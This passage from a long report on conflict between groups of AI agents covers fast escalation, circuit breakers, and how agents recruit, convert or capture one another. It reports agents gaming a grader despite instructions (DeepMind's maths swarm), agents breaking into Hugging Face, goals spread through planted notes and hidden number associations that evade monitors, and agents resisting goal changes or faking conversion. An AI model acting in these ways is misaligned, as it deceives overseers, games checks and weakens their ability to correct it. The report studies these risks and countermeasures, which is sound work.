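The faster a conflict moves, the more happens before anyone can intervene, even when speed doesn't change the outcome. Suppose two AI factions take turns retaliating, with one reply every 30 seconds, and a human needs 15 minutes to notice the conflict, understand it and stop it, which leaves time for 30 replies. If each reply does 20 percent more harm than the attack before it, the last does 1.2³⁰, or about 237 times, as much harm as the original attack. If each does 10 percent less, the last does about 4 percent as much.

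| Time between replies | Replies in 15 minutes | Last reply if each is 20% worse | Last reply if each is 10% milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 | 1.7 times the first attack | 0.73 times |
| 30 seconds | 30 | 237 times | 0.04 times |
| 15 seconds | 60 | about 56,000 times | 0.002 times |

When replies get milder, the total harm never exceeds ten times that of the first attack, however fast the systems respond. When they get more severe, each minute sooner that a human steps in prevents a lot of harm. Stepping in after seven and a half minutes instead of 15 would stop the exchange at about 15 times the original harm.

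Real exchanges would grow less smoothly than this. They would slow as targets ran out, and they could also escalate suddenly. In one game in *AI Arms and Influence*, a Gemini model reached all-out nuclear war by turn 4.

### The flash crash, Knight Capital and a flooded queue

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with American markets already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts. The 75,000 contracts tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. According to the official summary in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began trading them among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program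 sold faster.

In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, reported that the last six points of the fall took five milliseconds. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. Meanwhile, in the stock market, some shares briefly sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

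The crash came from how the programs' ordinary behaviour combined. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the fall as on the three days before. No one was attacking anyone, so this was not a conflict. AI agents could deepen such a fall. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) finds that 400 agents whose model sells when prices drop turn a crash of 9.2 percent into one of 17.3 percent, again without an attacker.

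Two years later the broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in its own software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the SEC, traces the loss to a technician who failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On 1 August 2012 an old program on that server started running again. While handling 212 small customer orders, it kept sending orders to the market without checking whether the customer orders had already been filled, and made over four million trades in about 45 minutes.

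Knight's staff had plenty of chances to stop it. Their systems had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the staff did not usually read such messages. Senior employees saw the holdings grow on a monitoring tool, but it lagged under heavy trading and could not block orders. While trying to fix the problem, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too. Knight lost about $10 million per minute of trading. A person could have disconnected the system in far less than 45 minutes, but the staff did not understand what was going wrong, and Knight had no rule for when to disconnect it.

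The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue wrote small programs that each asked for a place 30 times a second, so the agents themselves did not have to be fast. In the run with 2.4 million requests, the queue accepted about one in 20,000. A single program would have needed about 22 hours to send all 2.4 million, but 40 programs would have needed 33 minutes.

Gradient Institute expects loops like these to spread beyond finance. If thousands of shopping agents switch to the cheapest seller at once, that seller may raise its price. The agents will then all move to the next cheapest seller, which does the same.

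### Flash war and hyperwar

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, has warned of a "flash war", a military version of a stock market flash crash. Automated forces would react to one another so quickly that the fighting would escalate before people could control it. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (CNAS, 2018), his article, points out that battlefields have no equivalent of a stock exchange's power to halt trading.

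*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical way such a war could start. Millions of drones guard disputed borders, and leaders show toughness during negotiations by programming stricter rules into them. One side's drones cross a line, the automatic response crosses a deeper line, and so on until the war is global. Leaders who want to turn back find it difficult in practice, and doing so makes them look weak at home. In Richardson's terms, each stricter rule raises a or b. The escalation therefore depends on rules that answer each violation with a larger one, since drones that only blocked intruders could be just as fast without starting a war.

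Hyperwar, which some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", is a lasting condition in which war as a whole moves too fast for people to direct. Unlike a flash war, which would be an accident, hyperwar could be the normal way armies fight. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre suggested that hyperwar involving thousands of drones along an entire front was probably several decades away. Cyber conflict could reach that speed much sooner, because software needs no fuel or spare parts. Luisa Rodriguez records him saying in the same interview that people had adapted past malicious software to its defenders by hand, and that language models were not yet good enough at programming to do this. By August 2026, the agents in Anthropic's turf war were writing and disguising malicious software themselves.

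### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Military writers distinguish three roles for people in automated decisions:

| Role | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each attack | The machine waits |
| On the loop | Watches and can stop the machine | The machine carries on |
| Out of the loop | Sets the rules beforehand | The machine carries on, and nobody can stop it in time |

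Militaries have used machines with people on or out of the loop since at least the 1980s, mostly for defence. The crew of a US Navy warship can switch its air defences to an automatic mode that finds and shoots down incoming missiles without further approval. Countries have rarely used such modes in combat, and there have been accidents. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft. In October 2025, Scharre said that people still remotely controlled most of the drones in Ukraine. He added that American officers often promise to keep humans in the loop, although official US policy does not require it. The commitment is firmer for nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to keep those weapons under human control.

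A person's official role can differ from their actual one. If an exchange has a reply every 30 seconds and a supervisor needs 15 minutes to stop it, the supervisor is officially on the loop but can't stop the first 30 replies. Someone who has to approve a hundred attacks a minute is in the loop, but will probably approve them without looking.

Scharre expects competition to push people out of decisions. He quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who asked how the United States should respond to rivals whose machines made decisions faster but badly. An army that doubted its own systems might still have to use them to keep up. This pressure is limited, because under Lanchester's square law speed counts for less than numbers, and a fast system that makes bad choices wastes part of its advantage. It is strongest when a slow response is useless, as with an incoming missile, and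 much weaker for decisions about whether to widen a war.

Those larger decisions are also where human judgement has mattered most. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and thought five missiles made no sense as a first strike. He phoned the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds of a false alarm at only fifty-fifty. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have questioned the warning as Petrov did. Rodriguez replied that the language models she had talked to seemed able to weigh the stakes and could be trained to be cautious. She may be right about the reasoning, but Petrov also needed a few minutes to check, and a system built for speed may not leave time for that.

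*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) adds that AI could give commanders less time to judge what is happening in a battle and, at the same time, give diplomats less time to contain the wider crisis. Keeping a human in charge of each weapon would help only with the battlefield decisions.

### What keeps conflict slow

Faster thinking speeds up only part of an attack. Suppose an operation takes 10 hours of planning and 90 hours of moving equipment and making repairs. If AI did the planning a thousand times as fast, the operation would still take just over 90 hours. To finish much sooner, a faction would also have to speed up the transport and repairs.

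Better sensors can also slow a war down. Scharre says that soldiers in Ukraine cannot gather for an assault without drones seeing them, and that this is one reason the front lines hardly move. Shortages can slow a digital conflict. An agent can copy itself in seconds, but the copies need machines to run on, and a faction that has used up its stolen passwords has to find more. Fast repair could also prolong the conflict, because a side that restores its servers from backup within minutes is harder to defeat.

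Uncertainty about whether an attack will work gives a careful attacker reason to wait. Suppose an attack through a flaw in a rival's software has a 60 percent chance of success now, and another day of scouting would raise that to 80 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival repairs the flaw that day, waiting still raises the overall chance of success to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent. If the chance of repair exceeds 25 percent, the attacker does better to strike now, so fast repairs can encourage earlier attacks.

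However, uncertainty can also start wars. A country can count its rival's tanks and aircraft, but Scharre asks how it could know, without fighting, whether its drone software is better. A country that overestimates its software may expect to win quickly. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* lists many attackers who expected quick victories and ended up in long wars, from Germany in 1914 to Russia in 2022. It warns that AI may encourage the same mistake by seeming to offer a way to strike an enemy's leaders before they can respond. If a country made that mistake, physical limits would prolong the war rather than prevent it.

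### Could speed favour peace?

Faster machines can also communicate faster. Two agents could exchange thousands of offers in the time human diplomats need to arrange a meeting, and they could clear up a misunderstanding before either side had done much damage. Most of the turf wars between Anthropic's newer models ended within two hours. The work on delays also supports the idea that faster communication can help, since a contest that old information would destabilize can stay stable if each side sees the other's moves sooner.

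AI could also give people more time. Scharre thinks it might help nuclear commanders by detecting launches earlier and more reliably. Better surveillance also makes surprise attacks harder to prepare. The United States, for example, saw Russia's invasion of Ukraine coming and told its allies. A side that doubts it can surprise its enemy has less to gain from striking first.

But these benefits depend on offers speeding up more than attacks. If both speed up equally, the agents have no more chances to settle between attacks than they had before. Some of the steps that make peace credible are also hard to speed up. A rival may not believe an instant message because it takes so little effort to send, but pulling back drones or letting the rival inspect a data centre takes hours or days. An agent may also need its owner's consent before it can promise anything.

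Faster monitoring and communication therefore make peace more likely, while faster attacks make it less likely. A developer could allow fast communication without allowing fast attacks, for example by letting agents contact a rival at any time but requiring a delay before they retaliate. Competition discourages such delays, because a side that waits to retaliate has to endure the next attack.

### Circuit breakers

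A circuit breaker stops activity automatically once it passes a set limit. The five-second pause in May 2010 is the best-known example. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange's computers triggered it when waiting orders would have pushed the price more than six points at once. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Trading then restarted with an auction. According to CME Group, the price rose by over 40 points in the next three minutes.

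One recovery can't prove that pauses work, since nobody knows what the market would have done without the pause. But the fund's selling program kept running until about 2:51 p.m., when the price was already climbing, so the end of its selling didn't cause the recovery. More likely, the pause gave buyers time to return.

Other pauses on the same afternoon made things worse. Many firms had programmed their trading systems to stop when prices moved too far. The futures exchange had stopped everyone at once, but these systems stopped separately while the stock market kept running. The firms were the market's usual buyers, so without them there was nobody to take other people's sell orders, and shares ended up trading for a penny.

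Regulators then introduced coordinated halts. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that all US exchanges had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes current rules for share-index futures, which include a two-minute pause if a price moves more than 3.5 percent within an hour overnight.

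Several proposals would extend the idea to AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests breakers that react to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group of agents taking over a resource. They would first slow particular agents and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity until someone worked out what was happening. In the example where replies come every 30 seconds and grow by 20 percent, a breaker set to trip at ten times the original harm would stop the exchange after six and a half minutes. The human who arrives at 15 minutes would find harm at 11 times the original level instead of 237 times.

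The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes something similar for military AI. An exchange can halt all its traders at once, but two hostile factions usually have nothing between them that could stop both. A faction that stops alone is in the position of those firms in 2010, and may also be under attack. Even a shared pause would protect whatever the first attacker had just seized, so a faction might strike hard and then trigger the breaker on purpose. Pauses look most promising where both factions depend on the same company network or cloud provider, whose owner can cut off both.

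A circuit breaker also has to detect trouble from incomplete information, which *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* treats as a problem of controlling a system that can be only partly observed. It also argues that when all the agents share one model, the risk that they fail together remains unless someone prevents the fault or stops them all from depending on that model.

A state or company can limit its own systems without anyone else's agreement. For example, it could let automated defences shoot down missiles but require a person's approval to attack the launchers. In Richardson's equations, this lowers a, the strength of its response to its rival, which is sometimes enough to make the contest stable even if the rival changes nothing. If m and n are 1 and the rival responds with a strength of 2, the contest is stable as long as a is below 0.5.

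### Rough time ranges

The ranges below are guesses, informed by the cases above, for conflicts between AI systems with abilities close to today's.

| Kind of conflict | One exchange | Time to serious damage | Time to settle or recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital: accounts, programs, servers | Milliseconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Hours to weeks |
| Military: drones, missiles, bases | Seconds to hours | Hours to weeks | Weeks to years |
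| Industrial: chips, factories, power supply | Weeks to months | Months to years | Years to decades |

The digital row has the most evidence behind it. The futures price took 13 minutes to reach its lowest point after the fund began selling, and Knight's software ran for 45 minutes. Both cases involved far simpler programs than today's agents, in markets where regulators could cancel bad trades afterwards. The military row leaves out nuclear weapons, which could cause their worst damage within an hour. The industrial row is the least certain, because AI that ran factories and built robots could shorten the timescale considerably.

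A conflict may also move between rows. Agents that disabled a power grid could within minutes cause physical damage that takes months to repair, so people may have much less time to prevent the harm than they would need to undo it.

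## How one group of AI systems wins members from another

A faction can grow by starting new instances, but only if it has spare hardware to run them on. It can also win over its rival's agents, which shrinks the rival by the same number. If two factions have 100 agents each and ten change sides, the balance becomes 110 to 90. To reach the same ratio with new instances, a faction would have to start about 22.

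### Recruitment, conversion and capture

Recruitment leaves an agent's underlying goals unchanged, conversion changes them, and capture takes control of the agent or its hardware without its agreement.

A faction recruits an agent by offering something that serves a goal the agent already has, and converts it by giving it a new goal. Suppose a research agent needs more computing time to finish its task, and a faction offers some if the agent will map a rival's network. If the agent accepts, it has been recruited, and it will stop helping when the faction stops supplying computing time. If an agent instead reads a faction's case against factory farming and from then on works to end it, with no reward, the faction has converted it. But if the argument only showed the agent that joining would help with something it already wanted, the faction has recruited it.

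An agent whose captor retrains it is first captured and then converted. Until the retraining, it still has its old goals and may sabotage any work its captor gives it. The hardest case to classify is an agent that follows a rival's orders because it thinks they come from its owner. It still aims to serve its owner, so the rival has recruited it by deception. It would be captured if the rival controlled its account and could overrule it regardless of what it believed.

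These differences matter because they determine how a faction can lose the agent again:

| What happened to the agent | Type | What would end its service |
|---|---|---|
| A faction paid it | Recruitment | The payments stop, or a rival offers more |
| A faction misled it about whom it serves | Recruitment by deception | It learns the truth |
| A faction argued it into a new aim | Conversion | Its aim changes again |
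| A faction seized its hardware | Capture | The faction loses control |
| A faction seized and retrained it | Capture, then conversion | Someone retrains it or restores an older copy |

It can be hard to tell whether a rival has converted a language model or deceived it. A model's aims come partly from training and partly from its context (the instructions, messages and notes it reads as it works). If a rival slips new instructions into that context, the agent may pursue a new aim only because it believes its owner wants it to. One way to tell is to show the agent that the instructions were forged. If it goes back to its old task, it was misled, but if it keeps pursuing the new aim, it has a new goal, at least until someone clears its context.

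### Why an agent would refuse conversion

An agent that pursues a goal judges every plan by that goal, including any plan to change the goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that this gives AI systems a "drive" to protect their goals, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He expected it in almost all systems.

His later essay *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot that wants only to win games of chess. If someone tried to make it want to play checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. Suppose it now wins 60 games of chess a week and would win 30 after the change, along with many games of checkers. The altered robot would be satisfied with that result, but the present robot makes the decision, and it values only the chess wins.

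The same comparison explains the exceptions. A system that has run out of money might agree to promote a marketer's products in return for payment, if the alternative is to achieve nothing. A system facing defeat in war would rather accept altered goals that keep part of the old ones than be destroyed. If the chess robot's captor would otherwise dismantle it, even ten games a week are better than none. (When both sides give up part of their goals by agreement, the result is merging, which belongs with peace settlements.)

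If Omohundro is right, a faction of capable agents should find it easier to recruit other agents than to convert them to its goals, since a recruit gives up nothing it values. Conversions would mostly follow defeat or desperation. However, his argument assumes that the agent has a settled goal and can see when that goal is about to change. An agent whose aims shift a little with everything it reads may never face a clear choice between keeping its goal and losing it.

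### Goals that depend on context

Whether a current model keeps to its goal can depend on the situation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent models as traders in a simulated stock market and found that most kept to their assigned objective even under deliberate pressure to abandon it. But when a model took over from a weaker agent that had already strayed from the objective, it often continued to stray. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Perhaps the others treated the earlier behaviour as evidence of what they were supposed to do.

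Contact with other agents can also change how a model describes itself. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, gave four models personality questionnaires before and after games in which three players could cooperate or betray one another. The share of statements associated with psychopathy that Llama 3.3 agreed with rose by 17 percentage points after it played copies with the same instructions, and by 35 points when one opponent had instructions to cooperate and another to win by any means. By contrast, Qwen 2.5 became less antisocial on most measures, and the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed little.

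Repeating the model's original instructions at every turn made Llama's change worse, increasing it to 46 points. Adding statements that matched the model's own earlier answers, such as that it is important to treat people kindly, limited the change to one point. The original instructions told the model to be a competitive player, so repeating them may have reinforced the competition. Answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of a new goal, but the results suggest that a model's good conduct can depend on traits that aren't in its instructions.

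### When a goal spreads like an epidemic

A faction that converts one agent may gain many more if the convert passes the goal on. Let p be the chance that a convert persuades an agent it meets, c the number of agents it meets before it loses the goal, and v the share of agents that are immune. Each convert then produces an average of

R = p × c × (1 − v)

new converts. The goal spreads if R is greater than 1 and dies out if R is less than 1. Suppose p is 0.5, c is 6 and no agent is immune. R is then 3, and the tenth generation of converts would be about 20,000 times as large as the first if there were enough agents left to convert. Making more than two thirds of the agents immune would bring R below 1, so a defender need not protect every agent.

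Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that hostile instructions could copy themselves from one language-model agent to the next. In their simulated societies, the number of affected agents followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as few unaffected agents remained. Agents using GPT-4o ignored more of the hostile instructions than those using the older GPT-3.5, but did more harm once affected.

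*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied goals and beliefs that agents spread by persuading one another in ordinary messages. In one setting, six agents shared a programming project, and one of them had instructions to spread an idea. In the other, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings, keeping only their files. Some ideas were beliefs or goals, ranging from concern for whales to the dominance of AI over humans. Others called for a specific action, and agents that had picked up one of these passed it on in about half of their attempts. At that rate, such an idea spreads if each carrier meets more than two others.

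Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and models differed widely in how susceptible they were. In the programming team, the idea of AI dominance spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not among those running GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to ideas that called for action, so neither a model's general ability nor its resistance to one kind of idea predicts its resistance to another kind. Agents with no task or defined personality were the easiest to win over. Work protected the others mainly by distracting them, since agents that had picked up an idea often forgot to mention it.

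The most encouraging result is that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even after Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to develop ideas that could overcome it. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the other to drop the idea, so resistance spread too. They conclude that the risk is real but limited. The ideas had also gone through repeated rounds of selection for how well they spread, so they should have been more contagious than most that would arise by chance. However, the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that the mild results might only mean that researchers find it hard to invent the ideas that real groups of agents would spread.

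### Goals left for later agents

A newer experiment is more concerning. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) instructed an agent to pursue a misaligned goal that it had no means of achieving at the time. They then tested whether a later agent, with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, would act on notes the first had left. Across ten models, this happened in 58 percent of runs. It happened in 18 percent when the first agent's instructions described only its values, without stating a goal, and never when its instructions were ordinary.

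The more harmful goals spread in 48 percent of runs, compared with 68 percent for goals that were merely undesirable. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that more harmful goals spread less. Some later agents recognised the notes as hostile, and one left a warning for its successors. But in five of eight tests where unrelated notes kept piling up, the goal was still almost fully effective after 100 further sessions. Having another model screen the notes roughly halved the spread but did not stop it, partly because a bad goal can look like an ordinary office policy.

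Das and colleagues searched for instructions that would produce this behaviour, so 58 percent is not an estimate of how often it would happen by itself. It is also unclear whether the later agents had adopted the goal. They attempted the harmful act in 72 percent of runs where it was possible, but also in 32 percent of runs where the circumstances were wrong for it. An agent that had adopted the goal would probably have waited for a suitable moment. Many of these agents seem to have followed a note they took to be legitimate, which is closer to recruitment by deception.

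### Hidden associations

An agent can influence another without mentioning what it is promoting. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used numbers that a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, associated with particular animals. They had one agent praise such a number to a second, which then talked to a third, and so on along a chain of six. Nobody mentioned the animal in these conversations, but the agents became more likely to name it as their favourite. With the most effective number for lions, the first agent was 66 times as likely to name lions as it was with random numbers, and the sixth agent was about six times as likely.

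The effect on more serious behaviour was small. In a chain of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers associated with true answers to those associated with false ones. On a test of common misconceptions, even the most effective numbers produced a gap of less than two percentage points. Openly telling the model to behave badly lowered its score by about 15 points.

This channel would be hard to monitor because the messages contain nothing suspicious. But the associations are specific to each model, so a number that influences one model may have no effect on another. A faction could therefore use them more easily on instances of its own model than on a rival that runs a different model. It would also need much stronger effects than these to make a system switch sides.

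### The case for taking the spread of bad goals seriously

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that an AI which is safe at release could become dangerous during use through memetic spread, in which goals are copied from one instance to another. Redwood is most worried about long-term goals that require influence. An instance that wants to change company policy over the next year needs help from later instances, so it has a reason to leave them messages, whereas one that wants to finish today's report gains little from changing what they want. Long-term goals may therefore be the ones that spread, even if they start out rare.

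The argument can apply to goals that seem benign. In Redwood's example, an AI occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and leaves a note urging later instances to do something about it. Over many instances, this concern could grow into a motive for secretly taking power over the company.

Tests before release might miss all of this, because the goal may appear only in rare situations and may become dangerous only after a chain of notes and replies longer than any test can reproduce. Redwood therefore proposes repeating the tests during use, keeping separate memories for different groups of instances, and monitoring the instances with a copy that cannot read their shared notes. Developers can also restore the model to its original state.

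Redwood admitted the risk was speculative and said it knew of no clear examples. A 2026 follow-up, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, calls such spread the most plausible way for an AI to become consistently hostile in the near future, since the AI would not have to hide a bad goal throughout training and testing. Of the company reports it examined, only Anthropic's on Claude Mythos discussed the risk explicitly. Redwood still thought the outcome quite unlikely with current models, because they are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning.

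The experiments support part of this argument. Das and colleagues showed that an agent can pass on a goal it cannot achieve alone, and that values without a stated goal are sometimes enough. But they planted the misalignment themselves, so their work provides little evidence of how often it would arise. No one has shown that ambitious goals spread more easily, either. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects agents with such goals to seek more helpers, but finds it unclear whether each attempt is more likely to succeed.

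### Problems for a growing faction

A faction that tries to grow has to work out which agents are on its side. This is hard when both sides run the same model, because their agents write and reason alike. An agent can't simply trust its own copies either. Omohundro points out that a system is more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of its copies' commitment. Suppose 30 percent of the agents on a network belong to the faction, and a loyalty test passes 95 percent of them and 10 percent of outsiders. About one in five of the agents that pass will be outsiders. If the outsiders run the same model and half of them can give the right answers, about 55 percent of the agents that pass will be outsiders.

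Signing messages with secret keys can help agents detect impersonation, but a signature proves only that the sender holds the key. An enemy that captures a member may also get its key, and can then impersonate that member until the others find out. Agents that suspect impersonation may also turn away real allies. In the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, ideas spread much less when agents believed they were talking to strangers on a social network, and one agent refused because it could not verify the sender's identity.

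False converts are a different problem because they are truthful about their identity but lie about their goals. The drive to preserve goals makes false conversion likely. A defeated agent may prefer conversion to destruction, but it would do better to pretend, since it could then survive with its original goal intact. If one convert in ten is false, a group of ten converts has a 65 percent chance of containing at least one false convert, and a group of 50 is almost certain to. A faction can demand proof, such as an attack on the convert's old side, or start new members on work where they can do little damage. Both measures slow the faction's growth, and demanding proof could also escalate the conflict.

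A faction may also divide over who leads, because several copies may each decide to take charge for the same reasons, much as 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents picked the same name for their work. If the faction splits evenly between two leaders and the halves fight separately, its total strength falls by half under the square law. A simple rule, such as obeying the oldest instance, would settle who leads among agents that trust one another's records, but it would not resolve a dispute over the faction's purpose. Converts may follow the leader who seems most faithful to the goal, while paid recruits may follow the one who pays them.

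A goal may drift as it spreads. Papadopoulos and colleagues started one chain of agents with the idea that AI systems deserve moral consideration and rights. Later agents still passed on a tradition of taking one another seriously, but dropped the position on rights. In another chain, the idea of United States supremacy turned into an interest in the computer system the agents were running on. The new versions spread just as well as the originals, so a faction could gain members quickly while losing the purpose it was recruiting them for. Fixed wording reduces drift but gives a defender an exact text to search for.

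Some agents in these experiments also discussed converting or "purging" those that had not joined, sometimes soon after joining themselves. A faction that behaved this way might frighten some outsiders into joining, but would give others a reason to resist or pretend to join.

### Who joins first?

Agents may also hesitate because the first to join takes the greatest risk. Suppose joining is worth 10 to an agent if the faction wins and −6 if it loses, while staying out is worth 0. Suppose too that the faction's chance of winning equals the share s of agents that have joined. The agent should join when

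10s − 6(1 − s) > 0,

which means when s is above 37.5 percent. If losing were worth only −1, it should join at just over 9 percent.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must join before that person does. He used the idea to explain how riots start, but the same arithmetic works for AI agents. If 100 agents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, the agent with threshold 0 joins first, which brings in the agent with threshold 1. Those two bring in the agent with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join. This is a cascade, in which each agent that joins makes the next more likely to join.

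If one agent's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the agent with threshold 0 still joins, but no other agent will join after seeing only one do so, and the cascade stops. This change raises the average threshold by just 0.01. Granovetter warns against judging individuals by what the group does. An observer would see 100 rebels in the first group and one rebel among 99 loyal agents in the second, though the two groups are almost the same.

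If F(r) is the share of agents whose threshold is at or below r, the share that has joined at each step is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the condition for everyone to join. For every number L from 0 to one less than the size of the group, more than L members must have a threshold of L or lower. In the altered group this fails at L = 1, since only one agent has a threshold of 1 or lower.

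Identical copies in identical situations would all have the same threshold, which makes the result all or nothing:

| Group of 100 agents | How many join |
|---|---|
| Thresholds from 0 to 99 | 100 |
| The same, but with one threshold raised from 1 to 2 | 1 |
| All have threshold 1 | 0 |
| All have threshold 1, and one outsider joins first | All 100 |
| All have threshold 30, and 29 outsiders join first | 0 |
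| All have threshold 30, and 30 outsiders join first | All 100 |

Copies with a threshold of 1 will each join once one other copy has, so if none goes first, none ever joins. Macy and Evtushenko show that a little randomness can break this deadlock. If each of 100 such copies has a 1 percent chance of joining by mistake in a given round, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does, and the rest then follow. Mistakes are more likely to set off a larger group. If every copy needs to see five others join, the chance of at least five mistakes in one round is about 0.3 percent among 100 copies but 97 percent among 1,000.

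Real copies have different instructions and see different things, so their thresholds would vary somewhat. Their mistakes would also be less independent than in this calculation, since one misleading message could push many of them past their thresholds at once. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that when one instance becomes misaligned because of its situation, others in the same situation are likely to follow. It recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, because a monitor that shares their threshold might join them.

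A faction made up of many different models is more likely to contain an agent willing to defect first, but also more likely to have a gap between thresholds that stops the cascade. A defender may only need to make a few of the agents with the lowest thresholds more cautious, if it can identify them.

### Openness to argument

Agents that never changed their aims in response to an argument could not be converted this way. But they would also keep a mistaken goal after someone explained the mistake, and they might resist correction by their own developers. The Cooperative AI Foundation worries that training agents to withstand manipulation could have this effect.

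Agents that refuse to listen to others also work less well with them. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues simulated teams in which an attacker controlled one agent, and found a trade-off between the team's security and its ability to work together. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) also reports that stronger controls reduce harmful behaviour but make teams less efficient. The warning tested by Papadopoulos and colleagues may interfere less with teamwork, because it targets ideas that come with instructions to spread them, not ordinary advice.

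A hostile faction that can keep trying may win over even an AI system that is hard to persuade. If each argument has a 10 percent chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88 percent. A faction that runs the same model as its target could practise on its own copies first. An argument that worked on one copy might then work on thousands.

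A developer could let agents accept information from anyone but take new goals only from a principal whose identity they can verify. A colleague could still point out an error, and the principal could decide whether to change the goal. This rule should make conversion harder, but it would protect less against deception, because a rival could still get an agent's help by giving it false information, without changing the agent's goal.

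## Recruitment observed among AI agents

In two cases from the summer of 2026, AI agents joined one another in misconduct without researchers planting the idea, as is done in laboratory studies of spread. Agents in a mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind copied one another's cheating, and agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

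### DeepMind's mathematics swarm

To see how a large group of agents would collaborate, DeepMind set 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work on 71 problems that ranged from simple exercises to unproved conjectures (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof that passed the grading software. DeepMind told the agents not to cheat and warned them that cheating would earn zero credit. All the agents had the same core instructions, but each had a different mathematical persona, according to the technology site tbreak.

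After 57 minutes the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then one agent, prover-theta, noticed that the grader accepted proofs that redefined the symbols in a theorem, which could turn an unproved conjecture into something trivially true. Its fake proofs went into the library, where agents looking for good techniques found them and copied the trick. In the next 27 minutes the agents got proofs of the other 34 problems past the grader. That was one every 48 seconds, compared with an average of 92 seconds for the honest solutions, even though the problems solved honestly were presumably easier.

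DeepMind sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the trick despite their instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Only 38 of the 100 DeepMind agents knew about the trick, and of those, 24 objected and 14 cheated. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour also appeared in independent runs.

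It is hard to say how many agents would have cheated with more time, because the problems ran out before most of them noticed the cheating. If the other 62 had split the same way as the 38 that did notice, there would have been about 37 cheats and 63 objectors. But agents that noticed later would have seen more cheating go unpunished, which was one of the things that persuaded the converts.

### Why the converts gave in

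Each problem went permanently to the first agent that submitted an accepted proof, so an honest agent could get no credit for its work if a rival submitted a fake proof first. Prover-mu treated losing its credit as a risk until it saw other agents' fake proofs pass. It then concluded that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Prover-zeta recorded an "ethical dilemma", but cheated faster as fewer problems remained. Prover-nu tried to compete with real proofs, but gave up after cheating agents repeatedly claimed the problems it was working on.

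DeepMind's "converts" do not clearly fit the definition of conversion used here. They seem to have wanted credit for solving problems all along, and to have changed their view of how to get it. They weren't obviously recruits either, since the cheats were competing with one another and had little reason to want more cheats. The converts were more like the rioters in Granovetter's threshold model, who join once they see enough others join. The objectors behaved more like a faction, because they contacted other agents and tried to get them to act together.

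### Why the objectors failed

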